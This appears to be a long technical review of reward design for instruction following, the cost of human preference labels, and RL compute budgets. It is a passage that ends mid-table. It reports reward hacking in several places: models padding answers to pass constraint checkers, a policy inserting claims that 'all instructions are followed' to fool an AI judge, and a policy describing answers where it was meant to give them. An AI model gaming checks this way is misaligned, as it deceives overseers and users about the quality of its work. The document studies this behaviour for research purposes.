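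Strong models still had this problem in late 2026. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well until the response had to contain exactly five numbers. The model then wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Across the frontier models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

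Their diagnosis uses Bayes' rule. With x now standing for the request alone and c for the constraints:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x)

A good answer must satisfy the constraints and be a likely answer to the request, but the checker rewards only satisfying the constraints. The target for a yes/no oracle combines the same two requirements by multiplying the pass/fail verdict by the probability the reference model assigns to the answer.

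Rewarding likelihood directly taught the policy to write repetitive text that is easy to predict, so Yoon and colleagues limited the range of likelihoods that earns a bonus. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. They then calculate each answer's average log-probability per token, given only the request. These two averages usually serve as the lower and upper limits. An answer whose average falls between the limits earns a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer below the range earns only its ordinary reward, and an answer above it earns nothing.

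Suppose the limits on average log-probability are −1.2 and −0.8, and an answer satisfies two of its four constraints. The answer earns 0.6 if its average log-probability is −1.0, 0.5 if it is −1.5, and 0 if it is −0.6.

Yoon and colleagues compared this reward, called CALIF, with the plain checker on 95,373 prompts and five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer addressed the request.

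| Training | Constraints satisfied on IFBench | Quality of answer (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality steady but achieved less than half of the checker's gain. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint such as making every third word French would worsen even the best possible answer. On prompts that a policy had learned to pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checker and by 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison slightly favors CALIF, which passed fewer prompts and may have learned mainly the easier ones.

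Yoon and colleagues also tested broader instructions, using three benchmarks that score answers against rubrics and include requirements of meaning as well as form. Models trained with CALIF beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with only the plain checker did so in 14. For the smallest model without step-by-step reasoning, checker-only training lowered the share of complex instructions followed in full from 18.1% to 12.4%. A model can therefore improve on checkable constraints it wasn't trained on while getting worse at following instructions in general.

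### Rubrics and checklists

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge constraints that code cannot check, such as whether a letter is polite. The reward averages the two verdicts. They trained with GRPO on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To avoid unnatural requests, they had a model read an existing answer and write down constraints that the answer already satisfied.

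*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a checklist of yes/no questions to cover the whole request. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Its checklists led to better training when it wrote them after listing how several answers of varying quality could fail. The same model then scored pairs of answers on each checklist item, with help from a program where possible, and the policy learned from the pairs through DPO.

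In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) used several thousand expert-written rubrics to train a model that writes rubrics for new prompts, and trained another model to check answers against those rubrics. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Their benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, contains 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics. Many of the prompts are long conversations.

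| Source | Starting model | Test close to the training task | Test further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Tülu 3 SFT | IFEval, 68.4 to 84.5 | SysBench (system prompts), 33.2 to 54.7 |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | InFoBench (detailed requirements), 78.1 to 84.1 | Arena-Hard (general requests), 51.3 to 54.6 |
| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | AdvancedIF, 51.4 to 58.1 | MultiChallenge (long conversations), 37.4 to 40.3 |

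All three gains carried over to another benchmark. The largest came from the weakest starting point, an SFT model with no preference training, so the rows are hard to compare. Different starting points also make the results on general helpfulness hard to compare. Peng and colleagues report that their model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues observed a fall. The two Tülu models finished at almost the same level, 22.0 and 21.3. The contrast is weak evidence that adding a judge prevents the loss, because Peng and colleagues' model started low and the other had already learned from preferences.

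The title of the checklist paper is also slightly overstated. On AlpacaEval, which uses a judge to assess general quality, DPO with Skywork, a leading reward model, raised the score from 33.5 to 44.8, compared with 36.2 for checklists. Checklists did better on FollowBench, which tests increasingly constrained instructions. They raised the share of answers meeting every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while Skywork lowered it to 69.5%.

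A small rubric dataset can help too. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF. The share of perfect scores on 81 other prompts rose from 26% to 37%, and results on eight of IFEval's nine categories held steady or improved. The average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

A policy can exploit weaknesses in the judge. He and colleagues trained a policy that learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off early, and trained the judge on human verdicts. In the checklist experiments, the policy sometimes described an answer instead of giving one, until the researchers added a requirement to address the request directly.

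The designer must also decide how to combine the criteria. He et al. compared an all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the fraction of criteria met. All-or-nothing averaged 58.1 on AdvancedIF and the fraction 53.6, which they take as evidence that a strict reward teaches the model to satisfy the whole rubric. But on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, the fraction scored 64.4 and all-or-nothing 56.4. They also report an average of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two, but its three category scores average 52.8, which would make it the worst of the three rewards. The experiment doesn't settle which reward is better.

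### Putting the request into the reward

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces 34,258 training tasks that reward both content and form. Each task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to particular sections. In one task, a section of an article on the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and explain how the event began. A program checks the wording and a language model judges the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward and the other constraints for 90%, so a well-formatted document without substance earns very little reward.

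Training on these tasks produced large gains on unseen tasks of the same kind, while training on IFTrain barely helped and often led to answers that ignored the request. Training on IFTrain also lowered scores on AdvancedIF, while training on these tasks did not, which shows that they do less damage to other skills but not that they improve them.

Some of the strongest models still have difficulty following multiple constraints, depending on how the prompt arranges them. In Goldstein and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section but 0.71 when every constraint applied to the whole document, even though the whole-document prompts contained far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.88 to 0.65, and Kimi K3, the best model overall, fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

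## What the human judgments cost

The cost of human feedback depends mainly on how many judgments a project needs, how long each one takes and what the labellers earn. Developers also pay to train the labellers and check their work, and they may have to collect new judgments as the policy changes.

### How many judgments projects have used

Published projects have used from a few thousand judgments to more than a million. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which generally grew as more labellers joined. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, people checked only a small share of the data, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more pairs.

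| Project | Task | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing a story in a positive style | 5,000 choices of the best of four |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 choices of the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following instructions | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for 33,207 prompts |
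| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Helpful and safe conversation | Over 1 million pairs |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | General-purpose reward models | Fewer than 500,000 verified pairs |

These counts use different units. Choosing the best of four outputs gives three comparisons from one reading of the prompt. The 33,207 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many outputs each ranking covered. The Skywork figure is probably a loose upper limit, because its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all.

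Published counts also leave out some of the work. Ziegler and colleagues do not count the test questions that their labelling company used to screen freelancers, which they say can easily outnumber the training labels in a short project.

### Time, pay and a worked budget

Simple judgments take seconds. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech in about 26 paid hours, or 19 seconds per comment. Each label cost $0.083, including the platform's fee.

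Comparing long answers is much slower. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two answers to a deliberately difficult question. Marking passages in the answers took only 36 seconds more and yielded about nine extra training pairs. Annotators spend most of the time reading, so it makes sense to collect more from each reading. As with rankings, though, the extra pairs add less than separate comparisons would.

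Labellers spent thousands of hours on the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. Every thousand hours works out to 56 seconds per comparison, so even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes for each one. The researchers paid labellers by the hour regardless of output, which removed one reason to rush.

Prices vary widely, as times do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for judgments that took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) assume $1.30. They derive this figure from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples, so it covers only labellers' pay and may be too low.

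Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons and has labellers repeat 15% of them as a check. (In Stiennon's study, 10% to 20% of the labellers' questions came from a shared pool for this purpose.) After training, the developer collects another 50,000 comparisons using outputs from the improved policy, and again has labellers repeat 15% of them.

| Item | Judgments | At $0.10 | At $0.70 | At $1.30 |
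|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 50,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| Repeats for checking | 7,500 | $750 | $5,250 | $9,750 |
| Second batch, with repeats | 57,500 | $5,750 | $40,250 | $74,750 |
| Total | 115,000 | $11,500 | $80,500 | $149,500 |

Collecting three labels for each of the 100,000 comparisons would cost $390,000 at the highest price. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. They still usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Discarding labels from the less reliable labellers did not improve their reward models.

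Commercial contracts can cost several times as much as this budget. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as small. Buyers often throw out much of the data from the first weeks, when they and the vendor are still agreeing on what a good label is. Work that needs mathematicians or programmers has to be booked weeks ahead. A team whose training system is not ready may pay for comparisons between outputs of a model it has no confidence in.

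### Some tasks need far fewer labels

Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies to continue stories in a positive style, one with 5,000 human choices and the other with 20,000. Labellers preferred the first policy's text 48% of the time and the second's 52%, so quadrupling the labels made almost no difference. The split was similar for vivid description, at 47% to 53%.

Sentiment is probably easy to learn because pretrained models already represent it well. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model learned to classify sentiment from very few labels. The reward model then only has to learn which of the qualities it can already detect people want.

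The experiment doesn't show clearly how many labels summarisation needs. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 15,000 in 79% of comparisons, but lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60%. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one 62% of the time but narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Each comparison is between single training runs, which can differ by chance, and some labellers may have been checking mainly for copied sentences.

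### Why reward models need fresh labels

A reward model learns from comparisons of outputs that an earlier model generated. As the policy changes, it produces outputs that were rare or absent in that data, and the reward model's scores for them are less reliable. At a KL of 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so few of the original comparisons will have contained anything like it.

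Ziegler and colleagues collected some of their labels during training. After an initial batch, they requested three-quarters of the remaining labels in the first half of training. They retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during the run and paused training whenever the labellers fell behind.

For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained on labels collected during training to one trained on the same number collected beforehand. The preference rate is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table, which gives 65% for news articles. For the style tasks, it made no difference when the labels were collected. The sentiment policy had moved about 10 nats from the original model, so distance alone does not make old labels useless. Cheerful continuations were presumably common enough in the original model's output for the reward model to learn from them.

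Collecting labels during training was hard to manage. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, that worker's choices might already have shaped the reward model. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended freezing the reward model during each training run and collecting a new batch of labels afterwards.

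Stiennon and colleagues trained successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons between summaries. In nearly half of the last batch, both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy.

Such comparisons are the hardest to make. Labellers agreed with researchers between about 65% of the time, for the least skilled labellers on pairs of this kind, and 85%, for the most skilled on the easiest pairs. If the researcher's choice is taken as correct, a label with 85% agreement carries about 0.39 bits of information and one with 65% agreement carries 0.07, so it takes about six of the weaker labels to match one of the stronger. Meta had the same difficulty with *Llama 2*, as the share of pairs that labellers rated as nearly equal rose sharply from batch to batch. Developers therefore get less information for the same money as the policy improves.

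### Agreement between labellers and researchers

A large dataset is of little use if the labellers apply a different standard from the researchers. The table compares agreement in the two OpenAI summarisation projects and the 2019 sentiment task.

| Task | Agreement by chance | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, best of four (2019) | 25% | 38% or 44% | 62% |
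| Reddit summaries, best of four (2019) | 25% | 46% or 38% | 61% |
| Reddit summaries, better of two (2020) | 50% | 77% | 73% |

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) give two conflicting sets of figures for how often authors and labellers agreed. The main text puts their agreement at 38% on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The appendix gives those numbers as the agreement between pairs of labellers, and puts agreement between authors and labellers at 44% on sentiment and 38% on summaries. The appendix is probably right, because it lists each kind of pairing separately with a margin of error.

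Raw percentages exaggerate the improvement, since random choices agree twice as often with two options as with four. One correction is to rescale agreement so that chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On this scale, agreement between labellers and researchers on summaries rose from 17% in 2019 (28% using the main text's figure) to 54% in 2020, while agreement between researchers went from 48% to 46%. The task was about as ambiguous for researchers in both years, so closer supervision of the labellers probably explains much of the improvement.

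The 77% comes from a subset of pairs written by one supervised model, and it excludes cases in which either person had no preference. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% over the whole training set. To achieve this, they gave labellers paid training, ran a shared chat room, held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers. This took researchers' time, which a price per label does not include.

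### Replacing people with AI judges

An AI judge costs very little per label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic preference pair at about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. This covers writing the prompt and both answers and having a model choose between the answers 32 times. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

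One study trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, comparing human and synthetic data at equal budgets. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data was usually worse than spending it all on the better one.

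This comparison is good evidence about which dataset to buy, but weaker evidence about who judges better. The synthetic answers came from a recent model, while the human summarisation data compares summaries from 2020. SFT trains on the preferred answers, so better writing could explain much of the advantage, regardless of who judged the answers. The win rates also came from an AI judge, which agreed with two of the authors 66% to 78% of the time. The two authors agreed with each other about as often, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

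AI judges can also supply fresh comparisons throughout training, which would be impractical for people. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model compare each new piece of writing with a reference text. The policy earned a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Whenever it won, a stronger reference replaced the old one for that prompt. Judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so the program always put the policy's text second. This made winning harder and avoided judging each pair in both orders. The judge's agreement with people was 0.75. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 after SFT to 84.5 after reinforcement learning, although AI judges scored those benchmarks too.

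### Saving people for the difficult cases

A developer can also have an AI judge label everything and ask people to correct only its likely mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Strong agreement suggests that the label is right, while strong disagreement suggests an error, so they reverse those labels automatically. People label pairs from the uncertain region ranked just above the reversed ones.

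The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. By then, people had labelled about 9,700 pairs (6%) in a dialogue dataset and about 6,500 (7%) in a dataset of Reddit summaries.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred policies trained on the resulting labels to the SFT model.

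| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling difficult pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Every row used the same outputs, so the rows differ only in their labels. AI labels were nearly as good as human ones for summaries but gave no improvement over SFT for dialogue. Targeting the human labels helped far more than assigning the same number at random.

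The savings are less certain than they look, because the experiment reused two existing datasets instead of collecting new labels. The researchers considered the original labels too noisy, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its predictions. The experiment treated the resulting labels as human answers, but they are probably easier for another reward model to learn than real ones. Difficult pairs also take people longer to label, so labelling 6% of the pairs would cost more than 6% of the price of labelling them all.

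### Choosing informative comparisons

Even without an AI judge, a reward model can learn more from the same number of human comparisons if they are chosen well. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) arranged outputs in a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records, and chose pairings by how much information they were likely to provide. This beat random pairing when the labelling budget was small.

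Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on the pairs labellers disagreed on most gave the least accurate reward model, while a mixture of clear and disputed pairs gave the most accurate. They trained each model on 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon's data. When labellers split evenly, another vote gives little information about which output is better.

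The useful pairs are those on which the reward model is uncertain because it lacks data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for finding them. The method adds 100 small networks to a reward model, each of which estimates how likely one answer is to beat another. For every prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers, and the method sends the pair whose estimates vary most to be judged. If half the networks estimate 90% and half estimate 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all estimate 50%, the variance is zero and the method avoids the pair. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative was two ways of saying "positive".

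Both the reward model and the policy update after every 64 judgments. Earlier methods of this kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

With fewer than 20,000 judgments, the method matched the win rate of a conventional policy trained on 200,000 judgments collected beforehand, a tenfold reduction. At $1.30 each, the 180,000 judgments avoided would have cost $234,000. Some of the reduction comes from updating the models continuously, which did much better than the conventional method even with randomly chosen pairs.

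The paper's larger claim, that a million judgments with its method would match a billion with the conventional one, is an extrapolation. The experiments used only 200,000 training prompts, with one judgment each. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results, then extended their own method's curve to five times as much data and the conventional method's to 5,000 times as much. A small error in the slope of the conventional method's curve could greatly change the projected saving.

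Even the measured saving comes from simulated labellers. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback provided all the preference choices and also the win rates. The choices were random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the method also uses to learn. Real labellers get tired and change their standards, and their choices may not fit the formula.

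Human judgments also take time. Collecting 20,000 judgments in groups of 64 requires about 310 rounds. If 64 people each answered one question per round in two minutes, the rounds would take only about ten hours in total. But the developer would need all 64 people available at the same time and would have almost no time to check their work before it affected training. This problem led Ziegler and colleagues to recommend batches.

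### Human data compared with training compute

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of major labelling companies, including about $870 million for Scale AI, and divided the total by the compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

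The revenue total includes all the companies' customers and projects, whether or not the data went into one of those models. The compute total includes only the final training runs and leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio. Leaving out labellers whom the AI companies employ directly lowers it, but probably by less. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold in a year, largely because of one fast-growing company, Mercor. The whole industry is very unlikely to have grown that fast, since its total revenue in 2023 would then have been at most some tens of millions of dollars.

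Their two case studies depend on the price of a data point, which they assume to be $100.

| Model | Compute cost | Data points | Data cost at $100 each | Price at which data and compute cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $14 million | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $60,000 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute at $10 per data point. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assume for a preference sample, however, MiniMax-M1's data would cost $182,000, well below the cost of its compute. An expert needs far longer to produce a hard problem with a checked answer than a crowdworker needs to make a comparison, so $100 may be reasonable for new problems of that kind. But developers can reuse existing problems or have a model write them, and the calculation prices every data point as if a person had made it from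 scratch.

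## What the computation costs

A training run needs enough chip memory to hold all the models and enough chip time to do the arithmetic. PPO with four equal-sized networks needs more than twice the memory of SFT and several times the arithmetic per token. The total cost depends even more on how many tokens the policy generates and how efficiently the chips run during generation.

### Memory

Most large training runs use a version of Adam, an update rule that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each running average. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. The table applies these figures to models with 8 billion parameters.

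| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| GRPO with a program as judge and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 128 + 16 = 144 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference model | 256 + 32 = 288 GB |

An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so SFT needs at least two H100s and PPO at least four. DPO can avoid its extra 16 GB by computing all the reference probabilities before training, because its answers never change.

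These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores to compute its gradient. They also leave out the memory needed to generate text. Large systems often generate text on separate chips, which hold their own 16 GB copy of the policy. Those chips also cache results for every earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, or 2 GB for a 16,000-token answer.

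### Operations per token

Processing one token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Computing the gradient takes about 4N more. SFT therefore takes about 6N operations per token, which is 48 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model.

PPO runs each token through four networks and then trains two of them. If all four have N parameters, the count is:

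| Work on each token | One training pass | Four training passes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy generates it | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model, reference model and value network process it | 6N | 6N |
| Policy trains on it | 6N | 24N |
| Value network trains on it | 6N | 24N |
| Total | 20N | 56N |

PPO thus takes 3.3 times as many operations per token as SFT with one pass, and 9.3 times as many with the four passes that Stiennon and colleagues used. GRPO with a program as judge and no KL penalty takes only 8N, a third more than SFT. (These counts ignore attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model it adds about a quarter to the work of processing a token that follows 8,000 others.)

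### Why generating text uses chips poorly

In SFT the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. A policy generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the weights from memory. An H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the 16 billion operations for one token, so its arithmetic units would be busy 0.3% of the time.

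Generating many answers in parallel raises the busy share, because the chip reads the weights once per step for all of them. With 32 short answers, the busy share is about 11%. But the chip must also read a separate cache for each answer. Once the 32 answers reach 8,000 tokens each, their caches add 34 GB of reads to every step, and the busy share falls to about 4%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate training costs for the research group Epoch AI with the formula:

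cost = operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. On a chip with the H100's peak speed, rented at $2 an hour, 10²² operations would cost about $22,000 at 25% utilisation, $56,000 at 10% and $187,000 at 3%.

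More computing capacity sits idle when answers vary in length. If the average answer has 4,000 tokens and the longest has 14,000, a program that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its generating capacity idle toward the end. Training chips also sit idle if they have to wait for the batch.

Asynchronous sampling lets generation and training overlap. In PipelineRL, the version Khatri and colleagues adopted, some chips generate answers continuously while others train. After each update, the trainers send the new weights to the generators, which continue their half-finished answers. The beginning of an answer may therefore come from an older policy than the end, and the generators don't recompute the cached results for the beginning with the new weights. To limit the mismatch, the trainers pause if they get eight updates ahead of the generators.

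The alternative to PipelineRL that Khatri and colleagues tested generates enough answers for eight updates, then makes all eight. It reached a similar ceiling but needed considerably more compute to do so. They attribute PipelineRL's advantage to less idle time and fresher samples.

Their standard run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 for generation and 16 for training. Generation takes 2N operations per token and training takes 6N, so the training chips did three-quarters of the operations even though they were only a fifth of the chips. If both groups stayed busy, each generation chip did about a twelfth as many operations per second as each training chip. This explains how generation can account for most of the cost of a run, as Verma reports, but less than half of the operations.

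### Early runs

Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one chip running for one day) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation policy with reinforcement learning. Training used 1 million rollouts, each a summary of up to 48 tokens, so it averaged about 28 seconds of chip time per summary.

Much of this time seems to have been overhead, judging by the operation count. A post and its summary total at most 560 tokens, so four-pass PPO needs at most 210 trillion operations per rollout. Over 28 seconds, that is under 8 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's V100, a common training chip at the time, could do up to 125 trillion per second.

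Ouyang and colleagues reported InstructGPT's compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table gives their figures for the 175-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO-ptx) | 60 | 1.6% |

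Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much compute as SFT, and the two together took less than 2% as much as pretraining. A company that had already trained GPT-3 could therefore add both stages with little extra compute for the final runs. For a developer starting from someone else's pretrained model, reinforcement learning would have taken up most of the final-run compute.

Most of the factor of 12 probably came from the pretraining text that PPO-ptx mixes in to protect the model's other skills. If all eight pieces of this text for each of the 256,000 rollouts filled GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, training on them took 4.2 billion tokens × 6 × 175 billion parameters, or about 51 petaflop/s-days. That leaves 9 petaflop/s-days for generating the rollouts, comparing them with the reference model and training on them. This would be enough for rollouts of about 1,700 tokens, including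 the prompt, since the reward model and value network were much smaller than the policy. On this estimate, reinforcement learning alone took only about twice as much compute as SFT.

### Growth since 2022

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, more than twice InstructGPT's share. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the reinforcement learning would have cost $150,000 to $300,000.

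Compute for reinforcement learning then rose quickly at other companies. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These increases don't show what share of total training compute went to reinforcement learning, because the starting amounts are unknown. But a tenfold rise from R1-Zero's share would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and a second tenfold rise would bring it to 375%.

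At least one company has reported a model whose post-training took more compute than its pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it trained this programming model from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Cursor does not break down the post-training compute, which can include SFT and other steps as well as reinforcement learning. Some accounts say that reinforcement learning alone took more compute than pretraining, which may well be true but is not what Cursor reported. If nearly all of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, and the total only just exceeded pretraining, then the predecessor's reinforcement learning took about 5% as much compute as pretraining, close to R1-Zero's share.

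The gap in compute between reinforcement learning and SFT can also be much wider than it was in 2022. Before reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning. That fine-tuning takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,700 hours on one H100 at 25% utilisation. Their longest reinforcement-learning run took 100,000 GPU-hours on newer, faster chips.

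Longer rollouts account for part of the growth. The Reddit summarisation policy generated at most 48 tokens per summary, whereas Khatri and colleagues allowed about 14,000 per rollout. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, because the model edits files, runs commands and reads the results before it receives a reward.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. This limit is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, or 320 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well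 as pretraining. The largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement is only about most of the models. He attributes the recent growth in capabilities mainly to better algorithms, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan's essay does not divide the total between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it gives evidence of how much reinforcement learning can add. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on pretraining loss and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

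| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain the 22-point rise. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below o1. The comparison is little help in judging value for money, because it omits the compute used to build each model. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more compute on each answer.

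### Predicting the return on more compute

A developer deciding whether to double a training run needs to know how much improvement to expect. Khatri and colleagues fit this curve to a policy's pass rate after C GPU-hours:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

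For their longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. Suppose the policy started at 25%, so it could gain at most 64.5 − 25 = 39.5 percentage points. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075 and 1 / (1 + 0.075) is 0.93, so the policy has made 93% of the possible gain, or 36.7 points.

| GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 33.3% |
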